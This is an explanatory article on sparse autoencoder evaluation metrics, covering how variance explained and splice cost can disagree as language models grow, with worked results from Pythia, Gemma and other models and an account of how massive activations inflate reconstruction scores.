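# When Interpretability Metrics and Model Behavior Disagree as Models Grow

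## What do these tools measure, and what is an inversion?

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. A language model computes with far too many numbers for anyone to read one by one, so researchers build tools that replace part of the computation with something simpler, such as a short list of active features, a small classifier, or a sentence of English. They usually judge how good the replacement is by a proxy, a convenient score that stands in for what they want to know.

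An inversion is one way proxies can mislead as models grow. A tool scores better on a large model than on a small one, but its output disturbs the large model more when researchers put it back into each model. Inversions matter because the models people most want to inspect are large. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal notes from its interpretability team, calls one such tool, the sparse autoencoder, "valuable" for characterizing safety behaviors in the company's models, and mentions using the tool's features to monitor transcripts.

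### Activations and next-token loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To compute these probabilities, it passes the text through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. These numbers are called activations, and the most studied are those of the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running sum. It starts as the token's initial vector, and each layer reads from it and adds its own result. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Later layers have no other input, so a researcher who replaces the residual stream at one layer controls everything the rest of the model receives.

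The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is next-token cross-entropy. It is the average of $-\ln p$ over all positions in the text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat, and lower is better. Pythia-70M, the 70-million-parameter member of a family of open models, averages 4.54 nats on encyclopedia text, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 percent for the right token. The 6.9-billion-parameter model in the same family averages 2.97 nats, or about 5 percent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports both averages.

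### One activation through a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a much smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations of the model under study, called the subject model. It has a large dictionary of features but may use only a few of them for any one token. Researchers hope that each feature matches something a person could name. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) adapted the TopK variant from earlier work. In this variant, the researcher sets the number of features per token in advance, and this number, $k$, is the sparsity budget.

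One of Delisle and Tan's SAEs shows the steps. Its subject model is GPT-2, a 12-layer model, and it works on the residual stream in the middle of the stack, where each token has an activation $\mathbf{x}$ of 768 numbers. The dictionary has 3,072 features and $k$ is 64:

$$\mathbf{s} = W(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{m}) + \mathbf{c}, \qquad \mathbf{z} = \text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{s})), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{m}$$

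The encoder first subtracts $\mathbf{m}$, the average activation plus a learned offset. It multiplies the result by the matrix $W$ and adds a second offset, $\mathbf{c}$, to get a list $\mathbf{s}$ of scores, one for each of the 3,072 features. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, then TopK keeps the 64 largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The scores that remain are the strengths of the active features. To decode, the SAE uses the matrix $D$, whose columns are fixed directions in the 768-dimensional space, one per feature. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength, sums the results, and adds $\mathbf{m}$ back. This gives $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, which is again 768 numbers, close to $\mathbf{x}$ but not equal to it. The researcher then replaces $\mathbf{x}$ with $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ in GPT-2 and runs the five remaining layers.

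Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the squared distance $\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2$ small on average. Good reconstruction may also lead to good predictions after the splice, but the objective doesn't include next-token prediction, so the two have to be checked separately. Delisle and Tan trained on activations from five million tokens of Wikipedia text, passing over them about sixteen times.

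### The proxies

Researchers would prefer to compare an SAE's features with the features the subject model uses. Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that nobody knows what those features are in a large language model, so researchers use substitutes.

The most common substitute is variance explained, also written $R^2$. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite built on artificial activations whose true features are known, defines it in the standard way:

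$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t |x_t - \hat{x}_t|^2}{\sum_t |x_t - \bar{x}|^2}, \qquad \text{FVU} = 1 - R^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $\hat{x}_t$ is its reconstruction, and the bars around a difference give its length. The denominator is the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$. The score is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for no improvement on that guess. FVU is the fraction of variance unexplained. Averaged over five seeds (training runs that differ in their random starting point), the GPT-2 SAEs above have an FVU of 0.0044, so they explain 99.6 percent of the variance. Delisle and Tan also report a content FVU, which is the same ratio after removing the single direction along which the activations vary most.

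Papers compute variance explained in different ways. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error instead of its mean square, so it doesn't penalize a reconstruction that is off by the same constant everywhere. Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to length one before measuring error. The same percentage may therefore mean different things in different papers.

Cosine similarity is the average, over tokens, of

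$$\cos(\mathbf{x}, \hat{\mathbf{x}}) = \frac{\mathbf{x} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{x}}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|\,\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the reconstruction points the same way as the original activation, even if it is only half as long. It also weights every token equally, while variance explained gives most weight to tokens whose activations lie far from the average. The two metrics can therefore rank SAEs differently. In *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a research log on small Pythia models, they rank the SAEs for the smallest and largest models in opposite orders.

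A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains to predict one chosen property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is positive in tone. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method. A linear probe with a yes-or-no answer estimates the probability of "yes" as $\sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The proxy is the probe's accuracy on examples it was not trained on. High accuracy shows that the information is available in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this limit as well established, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies probing to SAEs by restricting the probe to a handful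 of features, often just one. If accuracy stays high, the SAE has concentrated the concept in those few features.

Automated scoring grades descriptions of features. One language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description. A judge model, which may be the same one, then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature. The score is the accuracy of these predictions. Descriptions that are too broad can score well. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier version of the method gave a high score to a description that covered every "stop".

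Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the computation that produced the output. When the explanation is a circuit, meaning a small set of model components said to perform a task, a common score is

$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is performance on the task, $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit disabled, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all the candidate components disabled. When the explanation is a model's own written reasoning, researchers may instead edit or cut the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Both tests involve running the model, which puts them nearer to behavior than reconstruction scores are.

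Proxies can be unreliable even when model size doesn't change. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on two subject models and found that gains on the usual proxies did not reliably lead to gains in practical uses. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, scored slightly worse than other designs on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction but did substantially better at keeping separate concepts apart. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme hypothetical case in which an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$ could reserve a feature for every possible activation, and so reconstruct activations perfectly without explaining anything.

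### Splice cost and the definition of an inversion

The basic behavioral measure is splice cost, the rise in cross-entropy when the reconstruction replaces the original activation:

$$C = \mathcal{L}(\hat{\mathbf{x}}) - \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x})$$

Delisle and Tan found that the splice raises GPT-2's loss by 0.081 nats, from 3.96 to 4.04. They used one SAE seed and 17,558 predictions. The SAE explains 99.6 percent of the variance, and splicing it in lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 8 percent of its former value.

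Splice cost is an average, so better predictions at some tokens can offset worse ones at others. Gao and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the full set of predicted probabilities before and after the splice and does not let such changes cancel. Karvonen and colleagues class loss recovered, a close relative of splice cost, as a proxy. Still, unlike reconstruction scores, splice cost is computed from the subject model's predictions.

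Suppose we apply the same kind of tool to two subject models, a smaller one $S$ and a larger one $L$. Let $P$ be a proxy for which higher is better (we reverse the sign of FVU), and let $C$ be splice cost.

- Inversion: $P_L > P_S$ and $C_L > C_S$. The proxy ranks the tool on the larger model better, and behavior ranks it worse.
- Reverse inversion: $P_L < P_S$ and $C_L < C_S$. The proxy ranks the tool on the larger model worse, and behavior ranks it better.

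Four invented numbers are enough to show both.

| Subject model | Variance explained | Splice cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.20 |

If B is the larger model, variance explained and damage both rose with size, which is an inversion. If A is the larger model, both fell with size, which is a reverse inversion.

Real measurements include both inversions and reverse inversions. The variance explained by Delisle and Tan's SAEs falls from 95.3 percent in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, to 93.3 percent in the nine-billion-parameter version. Splice cost also falls, from 0.089 to 0.080 nats, which makes this a reverse inversion. In the same data, the two Pythia models mentioned earlier give an inversion. The variance figures average five seeds for the smaller Gemma model and three for the larger, but each splice cost comes from one seed and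 about 18,000 predictions on a different sample of text, so the gap of 0.008 nats is suggestive at most.

The definition depends only on the direction of the two differences. If a proxy improves greatly while splice cost improves only slightly, the proxy overstates the improvement, but there is no inversion. The result also depends on the proxy, since the same two SAEs can show an inversion under variance explained but not under cosine similarity. Delisle and Tan use "inversion" differently, to mean that the features with the largest effect on the model are the least likely to reappear in a second training run.

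### Three meanings of scale

"Scale" can mean the size of the subject model, the width of the SAE's dictionary, or the tool's training budget. An inversion concerns the size of the subject model, but the other two affect the same scores and often change with model size.

Dictionary width alone can change the proxy. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the same GPT-2 model from ten starting points, the median FVU was 0.0080 at half the usual width, 0.0068 at the usual width and 0.0059 at double. Because of this effect, Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare reconstruction errors across widths. They also found, in a series of models built like GPT-4, that larger subject models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error at a fixed $k$. Using one dictionary size for every model therefore puts the tool at a disadvantage on larger models, and extra width can hide that disadvantage.

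A common compromise is to fix the ratio of features to activation dimensions. Delisle and Tan use four features per dimension, which gives 2,048 features for Pythia-70M and 16,384 for Pythia-6.9B. But they hold $k$ at 64, which is an eighth of the smaller model's dimensions and a sixty-fourth of the larger model's. Every choice of what to fix affects the comparison, so a claim about model size has to state which quantities stayed fixed. The claim is more convincing if it also holds under a second choice.

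Training budget is harder to match, because wider dictionaries learn more slowly. Gao and colleagues estimate that the number of tokens an SAE needs before it stops improving grows roughly as width to the power of 0.6 for GPT-2 and 0.65 for GPT-4. If Pythia behaves similarly, an eightfold wider dictionary needs about three and a half to four times as many tokens, so an equal budget leaves the larger model's SAE less fully trained. This can determine whether an inversion appears. *Transport Geometry as a Testable Hypothesis?* (mongoobi, 2026) reports an inversion between two Pythia models that was present in all four seeds at 10 million training tokens but absent at 50 million (one seed) and 100 million (three seeds). Training both SAEs until the ranking stops changing is therefore a stronger form of matching than giving them the same number of tokens.

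## Where has reconstruction improved with model size while behavior got worse?

The clearest documented case comes from two research logs on the Pythia models that a researcher who signs as mongoobi posted in February 2026. In the first, SAEs explained more of the variance in a larger model than in a smaller one but did proportionally more damage to the larger model's predictions. In the second, longer training removed the extra damage, although the SAEs still explained far more of the variance in the larger model.

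### Thirty-six SAEs at 10 million tokens

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* compares Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers and 512 activation dimensions, with Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. The author trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at three depths in each model, using six sparsity budgets at each depth, from 8 to 256 features per token. The author trained each of the 36 SAEs with one seed on 10 million tokens. Every dictionary had 32 features per activation dimension, or 16,384 for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger. The test text was 200 held-out sequences of 256 tokens, about 51,000 tokens.

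The layers compared match only roughly in depth. The late comparison is the weakest, because it compares the small model's last layer with a layer of the large model that has three more after it. The disagreement between reconstruction and behavior appeared at the middle depth, in layer 3 of the small model and layer 12 of the large one (counting from zero).

To measure behavior, the author used a patched-loss score:

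$$S = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{orig}}} = 2 - \frac{L_{\text{patched}}}{L_{\text{orig}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary next-token loss and $L_{\text{patched}}$ is its loss after the splice. A score of 1 means the splice left the loss unchanged, 0 means it doubled the loss, and a negative score means it more than doubled the loss.

The more common score is loss recovered. *VASAE* (2026), a paper on naming SAE features, gives the usual formula:

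$$R = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

The new term, $L_{\text{zero}}$, is the loss when zeros replace the activations. Both formulas have the splice cost in the numerator, but their denominators differ. Suppose a model's loss is 3 nats normally, 4 after the splice and 10 with zeros. Its patched-loss score is 0.67 and its loss recovered is 0.86. Scores from the two formulas therefore can't be compared without converting them.

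At the middle depth with $k = 8$, the SAEs explained 0.807 of the activation variance in the small model and 0.961 in the large one. But the patched-loss score fell from 0.340 to 0.235, meaning that splicing in the SAE raised the small model's loss by 66 percent and the large model's by 76.5 percent.

At all six sparsity budgets, the large model was ahead in variance explained, but the splice raised its loss more. The table shows both gaps in percentage points. Each point of extra loss increase corresponds to a gap of 0.01 in the patched-loss score.

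| Features per token ($k$) | Large model's lead in variance explained | Large model's extra rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15.4 | 10.6 |
| 16 | 11.2 | 6.8 |
| 32 | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| 128 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 256 | 1.7 | 3.7 |

The gap in patched-loss score is much smaller from $k = 32$ upward. According to the author, an SAE with very few features uses them for the directions with the most variance and misses others that matter for prediction, while an SAE with more features covers both. But the gap also shrinks because the splice does less damage at higher $k$, which leaves less room for the models to differ. The author's other figures imply that the splice at $k = 256$, the highest value tested, raised the loss by about 4 percent in the small model and about 8 percent in the large one. The ratio of the large model's damage to the small model's was greatest at this value.

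In nats, the loss added by splicing is the original loss multiplied by $1 - S$, and larger models start from a lower loss. At $k = 8$, splicing therefore added more nats to the large model's loss only if the small model's original loss was less than 16 percent higher than the large model's. The author reports only the ratio between each model's original and spliced losses. On Delisle and Tan's encyclopedia text, Pythia-70M's loss is 15 percent above that of Pythia-160M and 42 percent above that of Pythia-1.4B, and the 410M model lies between those last two in size. So the headline result at $k = 8$ may not be an inversion when measured in nats. The result at $k = 256$ probably is one, since the large model's proportional damage there was nearly twice the small model's.

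### A third model

The author then trained 12 more SAEs at the middle depth, adding Pythia-160M and using budgets from $k = 8$ to $k = 64$. Variance explained rose with model size at every budget. The patched-loss score fell with size at the two smallest budgets, from 0.372 to 0.331 to 0.269 at $k = 8$ and from 0.580 to 0.538 to 0.530 at $k = 16$. The smallest model also scored highest at $k = 32$ and $k = 64$, but there the 410M model scored higher than the 160M model, with 0.723 against 0.696 at $k = 32$ and 0.814 against 0.809 at $k = 64$.

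The second sweep also repeats part of the first. At $k = 8$, both original models scored about 0.03 higher than before, but the difference between them hardly changed (0.103 instead of 0.106). At $k = 32$, the difference shrank from 0.017 to 0.006, which is too small to say much about. The 95 percent intervals overlapped for every pair of models at every budget in this sweep. Those intervals reflect variation between test sequences but not between training runs.

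### How many extra features did the larger model need?

The same data can be used to estimate how many features each model needs to keep the damage at a fixed level. These estimates come from linear interpolation between the tested values of $k$ to find where each model reaches a target score.

| Depth | Permitted rise in loss | Features for 70M | Features for 410M | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
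| Early | 15% | 40.6 | 55.0 | 1.36 |
| Early | 10% | 62.0 | 106.9 | 1.72 |
| Middle | 15% | 71.2 | 98.0 | 1.38 |
| Middle | 10% | 116.5 | 187.6 | 1.61 |

The larger model needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many features, which the author calls a "tax" rather than a blow-up. The number of features grew less than the number of activation dimensions, which is twice as large in the 410M model. As a share of dimensions, the larger model therefore needed fewer features, 18 percent against the smaller model's 23 percent in the last row.

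Part of the extra requirement may come from how the target was defined. A 10 percent rise in loss is fewer nats for a model with a lower starting loss, so the larger model had to meet a stricter standard. The figures also come from only one seed per SAE, and the training budget turned out to be too small.

### Undertraining

The features of a TopK SAE learn unevenly. When TopK sets a feature to zero on a token, that feature adds nothing to the reconstruction, so it learns from the reconstruction error only on tokens where its activation is among the k largest.

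With $N$ training tokens and $m$ features in the dictionary, the average feature is active $Nk/m$ times during training. Both SAEs had 10 million training tokens and $k = 8$, so the average feature was active about 4,900 times in the small model's SAE and 2,400 times in the large model's, whose dictionary is twice as wide.

The author measured this with the alive fraction, the share of features that fire at least once on the test text. In the three-model sweep at $k = 8$, it was 15.2 percent for the 70M model, 12.9 percent for the 160M model and 11.9 percent for the 410M model. At $k = 64$, it was 83.8, 71.2 and 65.0 percent. Some of the silent features may be rare ones that would fire in a longer sample, but nearly nine in ten features were silent in the 410M model at $k = 8$, which is a large share of the dictionary.

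To find out whether the training budget mattered, the author retrained both middle-depth SAEs at $k = 32$ on ten times as many tokens:

| Subject model | Training tokens | Patched-loss score | Features alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 10 million | 0.731 | 61.7% |
| 410M | 10 million | 0.714 | 50.1% |
| 70M | 100 million | 0.898 | 94.7% |
| 410M | 100 million | 0.920 | 94.1% |

The alive fractions became almost equal, and the larger model began to do better than the small one. The larger model's damage fell from 28.6 to 8.0 percent of its original loss, while the small model's fell from 26.9 to 10.2 percent.

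A separate run at $k = 8$, on the small model only, shows why variance explained was such a poor warning sign. Increasing training from 10 million to 50 million tokens raised the patched-loss score from 0.340 to 0.670, halving the damage from the splice, and raised the alive fraction from 13.2 to 44.2 percent. Variance explained rose only from 0.807 to 0.863, so someone tracking it alone could easily have stopped training early.

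### The sign flips back

The sequel extends the comparison at $k = 8$, where the original gap was largest, to more tokens and more seeds. The differences below are again the 410M model minus the 70M model, as mongoobi reports them:

| Training tokens | Seeds | Patched-loss score (95% interval) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4 | −0.099 (−0.117 to −0.082) | +0.150 |
| 50 million | 1 | +0.018 | +0.108 |
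| 100 million | 3 | +0.009 (+0.004 to +0.013) | +0.096 |

At 10 million tokens the two measures disagreed in all four seeds, so the original finding did not depend on one random seed. But all the runs used the same training budget, which was too short for the wider dictionary, and repeating them with new seeds couldn't reveal that problem. The author accepted this as fair criticism of the first log.

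At 100 million tokens both measures favor the larger model, variance explained by a wide margin and the patched-loss score by very little. The direction of the patched-loss result also no longer depends on the units. Splicing raises the larger model's loss by a smaller proportion, and its starting loss should be lower, so the increase is smaller in nats too.

The author reports longer runs only for $k = 8$, 16 and 32. There is less reason to suspect undertraining at 64, 128 and 256, because each feature is active more often. However, the first log shows the clearest sign of an inversion in nats at $k = 256$, and that result comes from one seed and 10 million tokens and has not been checked.

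### What survives

At $k = 8$, the two metrics still differ in the size of the larger model's advantage, which is 0.096 on variance explained and 0.009 on the patched-loss score, a ratio of about ten to one. At $k = 16$, the ratio is about three to one. mongoobi takes this difference as evidence of a distortion that grows with model size and that longer training doesn't remove.

The ratio is hard to interpret by itself because a change of 0.01 in variance explained isn't comparable to a change of 0.01 in the patched-loss score. Proportional changes are more informative. If the small model's 50-million-token run from the first log is also the one in the sequel's comparison, unexplained variance was 0.137 for the small model and 0.029 for the large one, a drop of nearly four fifths. The damage from the splice went from 33 percent of the original loss to about 31 percent. The larger model's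 SAE seems several times better than the small model's when judged by variance explained, but only about as good when judged by predictions. Much of the difference probably comes from the larger model's activations varying more, which inflates variance explained.

We can be less sure that the difference is permanent. The gap in variance explained shrank from 0.150 to 0.108 to 0.096 as training increased, and it may shrink further. Three seeds at one budget can't show where it will settle, and the author also wanted larger budgets and more seeds.

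In the sequel, the author planned to test one explanation using a new measure, sensitivity-weighted distortion, which gives more weight to errors that affect the loss. The test would compare it with variance explained, cosine similarity and other proxies to see which best predicts the patched-loss score across models, budgets and seeds. The author expected results within 28 hours, but they don't seem to have appeared. The feed of the author's site, obiohagwu (2026), has six later posts up to April 8, on music, speech and smell, plus a diary entry, and the sequel's entry there still lists the test as running.

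### Has anyone repeated it?

There seems to be no independent replication. The nearest data come from Delisle and Tan, who were studying a different problem. They trained SAEs on four Pythia models, not including the 410M one, with $k = 64$ and only four features per dimension. Their variance-explained figures are averages over five seeds, or three for the largest model. Each measurement of how much splicing degrades the model comes from one seed and 17,571 predictions.

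| Subject model | Variance explained | Splice cost (nats) | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 97.96% | 0.176 | 3.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 98.97% | 0.159 | 4.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 99.14% | 0.108 | 3.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98.72% | 0.238 | 8.0% |

Across the first three models, variance explained rises with size and the loss added by splicing falls, so the proxy and behavior agree. From 1.4B to 6.9B both get worse, so they still agree. Of the six possible pairs, only the one already described, the smallest and largest models, is an inversion when the added loss is measured in nats. From 70M to 160M, the added loss falls in nats but rises very slightly as a percentage of the original loss, so this pair would also be an inversion under mongoobi's score.

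These SAEs also raise the loss much less than mongoobi's early ones. At the same layer of Pythia-70M and the same $k$, splicing in Delisle and Tan's SAE raises the loss by 3.9 percent, compared with 16 percent in mongoobi's three-model sweep. Their dictionary is an eighth as wide and was trained on about eight times as many examples, counting repeats. The test text was different, so the whole gap can't be attributed to training, but the comparison fits the view that 10 million tokens were too few for mongoobi's wide dictionaries.

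Undertraining could also explain the inversion between 70M and 6.9B. Delisle and Tan count a feature as alive if it fires on more than about one token in a thousand. By that standard, 98 percent of features are alive in the smallest model's SAE and 56 percent in the largest's. But the largest model's SAE has a wider dictionary, so its features fire less often on average. With 64 features active per token, the average feature fires on one token in 256, compared with one in 32 in the smallest model's SAE, so more features will fall below the threshold even after full training. Delisle and Tan don't report a longer training run for Pythia-6.9B, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

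## Why can variance explained and damage to the model come apart?

Longer training removed the reversal in mongoobi's runs, but the larger Pythia model's advantage was still much greater in variance explained than in its predictions. Part of that gap can come from how variance explained is calculated. It is a fraction, and a few extreme activations can make its denominator so large that errors in other activations barely change the result. A gap can also arise because the subject model's later layers respond strongly to errors in some directions and barely respond to errors in others.

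### Splitting the error along PC1

The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which activations vary most. Write $w_1$ for its share of the total variance $V$. Any reconstruction error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ has a part along PC1, $\mathbf{e}_\parallel$, and a part at right angles to it, $\mathbf{e}_\perp$. By Pythagoras' theorem the squared lengths add up, so

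$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{e}_\parallel\|^2}{V} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{e}_\perp\|^2}{V}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. The variance along PC1 is $w_1 V$, and the variance in all other directions together is $(1-w_1)V$. Dividing each part of the error by its own variance gives

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

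This equation is exact. Delisle and Tan found that SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, with less than 0.3 percent of the total error lying along it. Dropping that term leaves a simple rule:

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

In the nine models where they checked the rule, it was off by less than 0.2 percent.

Two invented models show how this can mislead:

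| Subject model | PC1's share of variance | Content FVU | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.003 |

The SAE on model B loses three times as large a fraction of the content as the SAE on model A, yet it explains 99.7 percent of the variance, compared with 98 percent for A. Content's share of the variance in B is a twentieth of its share in A, which more than offsets the greater loss. If B is the larger model and losing content damages predictions, the result is an inversion, in which the larger model's SAE explains more variance but does more damage.

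### Where the dominant direction comes from

A single direction can hold nearly all the variance because of massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements of them in LLaMA2-7B. In one hidden layer, the largest activation was about 2,600, while the median magnitude was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a short input were massive. They always fell in the same two dimensions, on the first token and on the first period or line break.

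These values barely change with the text. When Sun and colleagues set the four activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, the model stopped working, and its average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69 to 37 percent. When they set the same activations to their average values instead, accuracy stayed at 69 percent. The model's accuracy therefore depends on the values being present, but hardly on how they vary.

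Massive activations seem to give the model a place to put excess attention. In an attention layer, each token distributes weights over itself and the tokens before it, and the weights must add up to one. Models put much of this weight on a few uninformative tokens, called attention sinks, and these tokens carry the massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the connection in Llama and Qwen models to normalization, which rescales a token's activations before a layer uses them. After rescaling, a token with a massive activation has nearly the same activations whatever the text, so it can serve as a fixed target for attention. When Sun and colleagues trained models with explicit bias terms in their attention layers, the models did not develop massive activations.

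*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the spikes emerge within one layer and then keep a stable direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in six models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, a single number in the input to one feed-forward layer determines whether the spikes appear. Delisle and Tan measured the effect on variance in Pythia-160M, where PC1 accounts for 10 percent of the variance after the first layer, 21 percent after the second, 59 percent after the third and 93 percent after the fourth. In untrained copies of the same model, it accounts for about 5 percent at every layer, so training creates the imbalance.

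It takes very few tokens to do this. Suppose a fraction $p$ of tokens lies at a distance $M$ from all the others along one direction, and that ordinary variation in the remaining directions adds up to 1. The variance along the special direction is $p(1-p)M^2$, so

$$w_1 = \frac{p(1-p)M^2}{1 + p(1-p)M^2}$$

If one token in 128 is massive and $M$ is 30, PC1 already holds 87 percent of the variance.

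### Content error in real models

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs at the middle layer of ten models, with the settings described earlier. They cut every passage off at 128 tokens. They estimated PC1 from 50,000 training activations. For nine of the models, they measured total and content FVU on 200,000 held-out tokens.

Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B gave the most extreme result. PC1 holds 99.9 percent of its variance. Averaged over three seeds, the SAEs explain 99.96 percent of the total variance but miss 33 percent of the content variance, so total FVU understates the content error by a factor of about 890.

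The four Pythia models show how the two scores change as a model grows. Each figure is an average over five seeds, or three for the largest model.

| Subject model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 |

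From 70M to 1.4B, total FVU falls by more than half while content FVU doubles. Total FVU falls only because PC1 adds more variance to the denominator. If PC1's share had stayed at 81.9 percent, total FVU would also have doubled, to about 0.041.

The same arithmetic explains the only inversion in nats among the Pythia pairs in these data, which is between the 70M and 6.9B models. The SAE on the 6.9B model has the lower total FVU, but its content FVU is two and a half times as high, which is consistent with the larger increase in loss when it is spliced in. Content FVU isn't a reliable guide to behavior either. By that measure, the SAE on the 1.4B model is much worse than the one on the 70M model, but splicing it in adds fewer nats to the loss.

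Every SAE had 64 features per token, but content in the larger models spreads over more directions, so the same number of features covers less of it. When Delisle and Tan kept the 64 largest principal components after PC1, they lost 34 percent of the content variance in Pythia-70M and 74 percent in Pythia-6.9B. The rise in content FVU therefore doesn't mean that larger models are inherently less suited to SAEs.

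In the Gemma family, PC1's share of the variance instead falls, from 77.6 percent in the two-billion-parameter model to 69.3 percent in the nine-billion one. Total FVU rises by 43 percent, from 0.0467 to 0.0667, while content FVU rises by only 4 percent, from 0.208 to 0.217. If PC1's share had stayed the same, total FVU would have risen only to 0.0487. These two models show a reverse inversion, in which variance explained got worse and splice cost got slightly better, and the change in PC1's share also accounts for most of the drop in variance explained here.

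### Does PC1's share grow with model size?

The denominator can systematically produce inversions only if PC1's share tends to rise with model size. The share rises over the first three Pythia sizes and then dips, while in Gemma it falls. GPT-2 has the same depth and width as Pythia-160M, but its share is 96.9 percent, higher than that of Pythia-6.9B. Massive activations also follow no simple trend with model size in Sun and colleagues' data. The largest is about 2,600 in LLaMA2-7B, about 1,300 in LLaMA2-13B and over 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B.

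Some of the rise within Pythia may also reflect layer depth. The middle layer of the six-layer 70M model has only two layers after it, and massive activations fade toward the end of a model. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share drops from 87 percent to 45 percent within two layers near the end. In Pythia-1.4B, it is 93 percent in the middle and 11 percent at the last layer. Comparing the Pythia models at other depths could show a different trend.

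The share varies widely between models, and two families don't establish a general rule about size. In the pair mongoobi studied, the larger model likely has the higher share, but this hasn't been measured. Pythia-410M lies between two models in size whose shares are 93 and 96 percent. If its share were 95 percent and Pythia-70M's were 82 percent, the denominator alone would cut total FVU by a factor of 3.6, with no change in content reconstruction. The actual drop after long training was a factor of about 4.7, so the denominator could explain most of it. But the shares in this estimate come from Delisle and Tan's short Wikipedia passages, and mongoobi tested longer sequences.

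### Context length and token choice

The length of the test passages matters because massive activations occur on a few tokens, many of them near the start of a text, so these tokens make up a smaller share of longer passages. Delisle and Tan ran one publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M on passages of three lengths, using 100,000 tokens for each length. The "formula" column uses the expression above with $M = 30$ and one massive token per passage.

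| Passage length | PC1's share, measured | PC1's share, formula | Variance explained | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 88% | 87% | 97.6% | 0.194 |
| 512 | 67% | 64% | 93.7% | 0.189 |
| 2,049 | 33% | 31% | 88.1% | 0.178 |

Every row uses the same SAE and subject model. As the passages get longer, variance explained falls by more than nine points, while content reconstruction gets slightly better. Delisle and Tan made the longest passages by joining texts with separator tokens, which may also affect the result, but the close fit of such a crude formula suggests that dilution accounts for most of the drop.

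Leaving out the first token can change the share even more, and the effect depends on where each model keeps its massive activations:

| Subject model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

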